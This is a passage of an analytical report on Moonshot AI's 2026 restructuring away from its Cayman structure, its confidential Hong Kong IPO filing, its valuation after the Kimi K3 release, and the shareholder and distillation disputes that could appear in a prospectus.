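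Most of the news from those months came from unnamed sources, but there is some public evidence in company registration records and a few statements by Moonshot. Mainland companies must register changes in their shareholders, managers and capital, and Chinese news services follow these entries through Tianyancha, a commercial database.

| Reported in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Email telling shareholders that the offshore structure will go | Unnamed people |
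| 9 July | State-backed fund and others become shareholders of the mainland company | Register |
| 19 July | Resolution on a Hong Kong IPO sent to shareholders | Unnamed people |
| 30 July | Mainland company becomes a joint-stock company | Register |
| 3 August | Denial that Moonshot will apply in August | Company |
| 2 September | Confidential application in Hong Kong | Unnamed people |
| 10 September | Second listing in Shanghai under consideration | Unnamed people |
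| 6 October | Private round at $50 billion almost complete, listing planned for early 2027 | Unnamed people |
| 13 November | Investors' stakes moving out of the Cayman company | Unnamed people |

### Closing the Cayman company

Moonshot first asked for an exemption for its VIE, which would have left the shares, contracts and investors' rights unchanged. Nobody has reported when it asked or whether the CSRC formally refused. The Next Web infers from the later change of plan that Moonshot's lawyers thought an exemption unlikely. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Moonshot was talking to lawyers about a restructuring by the time it was closing its funding round at an $18 billion valuation.

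The May email committed Moonshot to dismantling the structure. Moonshot also had to reassure the dollar funds, and CnTechPost reports that it planned a joint venture in which foreign backers could keep their investments. Such a venture normally has both Chinese and foreign owners. This would address the funds' main worry, but Moonshot had used a VIE because China limits foreign ownership of internet services. No report explains how the joint venture would comply with those limits.

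The first visible change came in July, when 鞭牛士's *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026) reported that a technology fund linked to China's national social security fund had become a shareholder of the Beijing company, along with a Shenzhen investment fund and others. A month later, the Financial Times reported that Moonshot was bringing in state-backed investors in the hope of winning regulators' approval, according to 杨's *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构* (2026) on the technology news site DoNews. The register confirms the investment, but the evidence for the motive is the newspaper's reporting.

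State investors can get better terms than private ones. When DeepSeek raised money, commercial investors accepted a five-year lock-up and no voting rights, while a state AI fund received voting rights and had no lock-up, according to Fortune (2026). Moonshot has not published the terms it gave its state-backed shareholders.

On 29 July the Beijing company changed from a limited liability company into a joint-stock company. It needed to do this to sell H shares, because a joint-stock company divides its capital into equal shares that it can offer to the public. 李 (2026), in *月之暗面资本化进程提速*, adds that Yang became chairman as well as manager, Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, joined the board, and the company registered Song Sijia as head of finance.

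Moonshot was still registered as a company owned or controlled by individuals. In China, a company's registered type normally shows whether it has foreign investment, so the dollar funds had probably not yet become direct shareholders.

Changes in registered capital give a rough idea of how the move progressed. Registered capital is the sum shareholders have committed to pay the company for their holdings, and it can be tiny compared with the company's value. Moonshot's started the year at 1 million yuan (about $150,000). After the July increase, 第一财经's *月之暗面增资至224万 增幅约47%* (2026) reported a further rise to 2.24 million yuan in August, 每日经济新闻's *月之暗面增资至约1158万 增幅约417%* (2026) reported one to about 11.58 million in September, and 财经网's *月之暗面增资至约1437万* (2026) reported one to about 14.37 million in October.

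| Reported | Registered capital before | After | Increase | New capital as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 1.00 million yuan | 1.52 million | 52% | 34% |
| 14 August | 1.52 million | 2.24 million | 47% | 32% |
| 24 September | 2.24 million | 11.58 million | 417% | 81% |
| 10 October | 11.58 million | 14.37 million | 24% | 19% |

New funding alone cannot explain these increases. A round that sells 10% of a company, as Moonshot's May and July rounds did, raises its registered capital by about 11%. The round at $50 billion would have had to raise about $12 billion to account for the October increase on its own.

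Offshore investors may instead have been taking up shares in the Beijing company to replace their Cayman shares, or Moonshot may have turned reserves into extra shares for existing shareholders. The first explanation fits the restructuring better, but the notices name only Yang, his colleague Zhou Xinyu and the Shenzhen fund, followed by "and others". Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Xiaohongshu and 5Y Capital could be among those others or could still hold their shares offshore.

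Yang very likely received some of the new shares too. Otherwise, his registered stake would have fallen from 79% to about 5.5%, which would be very low for a founder who still runs the company.

According to 钛媒体's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 13 November that Moonshot planned, as the last step, to end the Cayman company's operations and buy back early investors' shares. These investors would then put the money into the main mainland company. They might still be able to deal in dollars through a company outside the mainland, an arrangement similar to the one Moonshot promised in May.

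At Lantern, an imaginary chatbot maker, the dollar fund would sell its shares in Lantern Cayman back to that company and use the cash to buy shares in Lantern Beijing. Lantern could then end the contracts between the two companies, since they would no longer have a purpose. Regulators could see the name of the fund, or of a company it controls, in the mainland register.

The Cayman company could not have paid full value for the buy-back from the money it had raised. An investor that bought 36% of Moonshot by March 2024 and nothing since would have held about 22% after the July 2026 round. At a $50 billion valuation, that stake was worth about $11 billion, more than the $8 billion or so that Moonshot had raised in its six best-documented rounds up to then. Either the buy-back price was much lower, or the same cash was reused several times as one investor after another moved.

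### The resolution and the application

In July, Moonshot began asking its shareholders to approve a Hong Kong IPO. Bloomberg's sources said in *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* that the company had sent shareholders a formal resolution and could list within six months. They also said Moonshot had decided the time was right once ARR reached $300 million in June. A resolution is a much firmer step than talking to banks because it puts a definite plan to people who can reject it. Bloomberg did not report how the shareholders voted.

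On the afternoon of 3 August, 东方财富网's *月之暗面计划最早于本月内提交香港IPO申请* (2026) relayed a report that Moonshot might apply for a Hong Kong IPO that month and raise about $3 billion. Less than two hours later, 香港商報 reported in a headline that the company denied it would apply that month (*月之暗面否認本月內提交香港IPO申請*, 2026).

Moonshot's denial covered an application in August but not one in September. According to Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, the Chinese outlet LatePost reported on 2 September that Moonshot had applied confidentially. TechNode dates the application only to that week, which began on Monday 31 August. If Moonshot applied on 1 or 2 September, its denial was accurate. Either way, readers who took the denial to mean that no application was near were mistaken.

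Moonshot declined to comment, and a confidential application leaves no public record. But Reuters had three sources of its own for the filing, and the register shows that Moonshot had already adopted the legal form it needed to sell H shares.

The size of the offering was less settled. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) gives a target of $3 billion, which it says could change with market conditions. A day later, 金融界's *月之暗面据悉计划今年在香港进行IPO 寻求募资至多50亿美元* (2026) relayed a figure of up to $5 billion. If investors valued Moonshot at $50 billion before the new money, they would own 5.7% of the company after a $3 billion offering, or 9.1% after a $5 billion one.

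### Why the target moved to early 2027

The expected listing date also moved. In late July and again on 4 September, reports put the listing before the end of 2026. In August, two of the Financial Times' three sources expected it in 2027, and the third thought it could come sooner if Moonshot settled its regulatory problems. By 10 September the target was the first quarter of 2027, and it remained so on 6 October, according to 东方财富网's *月之暗面据悉即将完成IPO前融资 估值将达500亿美元* (2026).

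The exchange requires late private funding to close at least 28 clear days before the application or 120 days before the listing, which could account for much of the delay. According to 杨, the Chinese outlet IPO早知道 reported in August that Moonshot had told investors the round would close on 27 August and the company would apply by 30 September. An application in the last week of September would have met the 28-day condition.

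Moonshot instead applied at the start of the month, less than a week after the planned closing date. From then on, trading could not begin until 120 days after the last of the money arrived. Even if it had all arrived on 27 August, trading could not have begun before 26 December. The round was still open on 6 October, so the earliest date moved to 4 February 2027. If the last of the money came at the end of October, the earliest date was 1 March.

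The CSRC could take even longer. Moonshot's filing with it was due by about 7 September. If Moonshot filed then, the usual wait for companies without a VIE, 190 or 252 days, would end in mid-March or mid-May 2027. The exchange's hearing and the offering would still have to follow. A listing in the first quarter was possible only if the CSRC handled Moonshot faster than most companies.

The CSRC might also have wanted the restructuring finished. One source told the South China Morning Post in September that it was incomplete, and Moonshot was still working on it when the Journal reported in November.

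### A second listing in Shanghai

Eight days after news of the application, the South China Morning Post reported that Moonshot might also list in Shanghai. *消息称月之暗面考虑港沪两地双重上市* (杨, 2026) attributes the newspaper's report to two unnamed people. One said that Moonshot had mentioned a mainland listing to investors after discussing the Hong Kong plan with them in July. The other said the STAR Market was the likely board and expected talks about it to begin soon. The Shanghai plan was therefore at an earlier stage in September 2026 than the Hong Kong plan had been in March, when Moonshot had already met banks.

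The sources gave two reasons: weak prices for AI shares in Hong Kong and the large number of companies waiting to list there. MiniMax had lost more than 60% of its March value by then. Ruberry also mentions the queue. Moonshot planned to list in Hong Kong first, so adding a Shanghai listing would not have let it avoid the queue, but would have opened a second pool of investors for later fundraising. Shanghai's STAR Market had recently attracted the memory-chip maker ChangXin and the robot maker Unitree.

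The restructuring made the Shanghai plan far more practical. Mainland exchanges rarely list Cayman companies, but a mainland joint-stock company can sell one class of shares in Hong Kong and another in Shanghai. Beijing's pressure to move onshore hurt Moonshot, but this was one benefit. The plan is also slight evidence that Moonshot did not want only foreign capital.

### Kimi K3 and the last private rounds

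Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July and published its parameters on 27 July. The company said K3 beat every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on overall capability. Bloomberg's sources said Moonshot was already preparing to go ahead with the IPO before the release, and the sales figure they gave as the trigger dates from June.

The model did make investors much keener. The July round closed early and raised more than $3.5 billion, over three times the original target, at a post-money valuation of $35 billion, according to an unnamed person close to the company cited by 李. Bloomberg reported nearly the same figures and attributed the demand to K3, according to 凤凰网科技's *月之暗面完成工商变更登记 市场主体类型变更为股份有限公司* (2026). The price barely changed, since investors had been discussing more than $30 billion before the round closed and the final pre-money valuation was about $31.5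 billion. The model had a larger effect on the next round, the last before the IPO. Moonshot brought it forward from August and asked for a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, 43% above July's post-money valuation.

Sacra reports that this round closed in October at a valuation of about $50 billion. If an investor had bought in March at $18 billion, the company's valuation would have risen to about 2.8 times that level in about seven months, though part of the increase was new money and the investor's percentage stake would have fallen.

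Sales grew even faster. Zhang Yutong wrote on social media, without giving a figure, that ARR had multiplied after K3's release. This is one of the few public statements anyone at Moonshot has made about revenue. Sacra puts the $50 billion valuation at roughly 50 times August's ARR, which implies ARR of about $1 billion. In July, the bank Nomura had expected Moonshot to reach that level only at the end of the year. The multiple was lower than in March, when investors were discussing 90 times ARR.

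Nomura estimated Moonshot's sales at $400 million to $500 million for the middle of 2026, well above the $300 million that Bloomberg reported for June. Sacra also reports that Moonshot was aiming for $2 billion by the end of 2026.

Whether the new demand will last or make money is less certain. More than 70% of new users after K3's release came from outside China, according to Sacra. Newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu have already beaten K3's July test results. China Money Network reports that demand strained Moonshot's computing capacity, and ARR does not include the cost of that capacity.

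K3's licence also gave Moonshot a way to charge companies that run its free model for others. A business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. The company was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but accounts differ on how they would split the revenue. Sacra reports that Moonshot was asking for up to 30% of K3 revenue, while 杨 reports that the cloud companies would keep up to 30%. On $100 million of sales, Moonshot would receive at most $30 million in the first case and at least $70 million in the second. Sacra's version is more plausible because the cloud companies would be paying for the chips and electricity.

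### Disputes that could appear in a prospectus

The claim by Yang's earlier company, Recurrent AI, continued after five investors withdrew their case in November 2024. In October 2026, Reuters reported that the dispute was in arbitration in Hong Kong and that Moonshot's executives were in talks to settle it (published by AsiaOne as *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder ahead of planned*, 2026). Recurrent AI's lawyers had written to Moonshot's investors on 11 March, about two weeks before Bloomberg reported the talks with the banks, so CICC and Goldman would have had reason to ask about the claim from the start.

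The letter accused Yang and Zhang Yutao, Moonshot's chief technology officer, of setting up Moonshot without approval from Recurrent's board and enriching themselves at Recurrent's expense. It also alleged, without evidence, that someone had moved servers holding important training data to a Moonshot subsidiary in April 2023. Yang has denied wrongdoing and said Recurrent's board members had agreed to the new company. In 2024 the executives' lawyer said the case "lacked both legal and factual basis".

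Recurrent received 9.5% of Moonshot's original shares when Yang founded the company. It and its investors now want compensation equal to another 10.5% of those shares. One of Reuters' sources said this could be worth more than $700 million at a valuation of $30 billion, or about 2.3% of the company. If 10.5% of the original shares equals 2.3% of the company, all the original shares now make up roughly 22% of Moonshot. Unless Yang received more shares later, he and his co-founders would own about a fifth of the company, far less than the 79% in the older mainland record.

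Reuters' source did not expect the dispute to stop the IPO. The disputed sum is small compared with a $50 billion valuation, but an unresolved claim measured in shares would make the ownership section of a prospectus harder to write. Settling before the hearing would be simpler for the sponsors.

The financial risk from American accusations is harder to estimate. According to Sacra, Anthropic accused Moonshot in September of unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's answers). In October The Information reported that Moonshot had used outputs from OpenAI's Astra model to develop Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had not publicly answered either allegation. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Moonshot, so they have an interest in the outcome, but they also have better access than outsiders to the records of who used their models.

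The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* that those controls do not cover capital. Moonshot could therefore raise money in Hong Kong without breaking them. China Money Network mentions American officials' scrutiny of Moonshot over "alleged technology infringements", a phrase broad enough to include chips, but gives no details.

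If officials accused Moonshot of using banned chips, its lawyers would have to decide how much to disclose about the computers that trained K3. A detailed account could help American investigators, but if a vague one proved misleading, investors could bring claims against the directors and sponsors. Moonshot would also have to explain the risk to sales, since it was gaining most of its new users abroad and hoped to sell K3 through three American cloud companies. Because Moonshot applied confidentially, investors would not see these disclosures until after the exchange's hearing.
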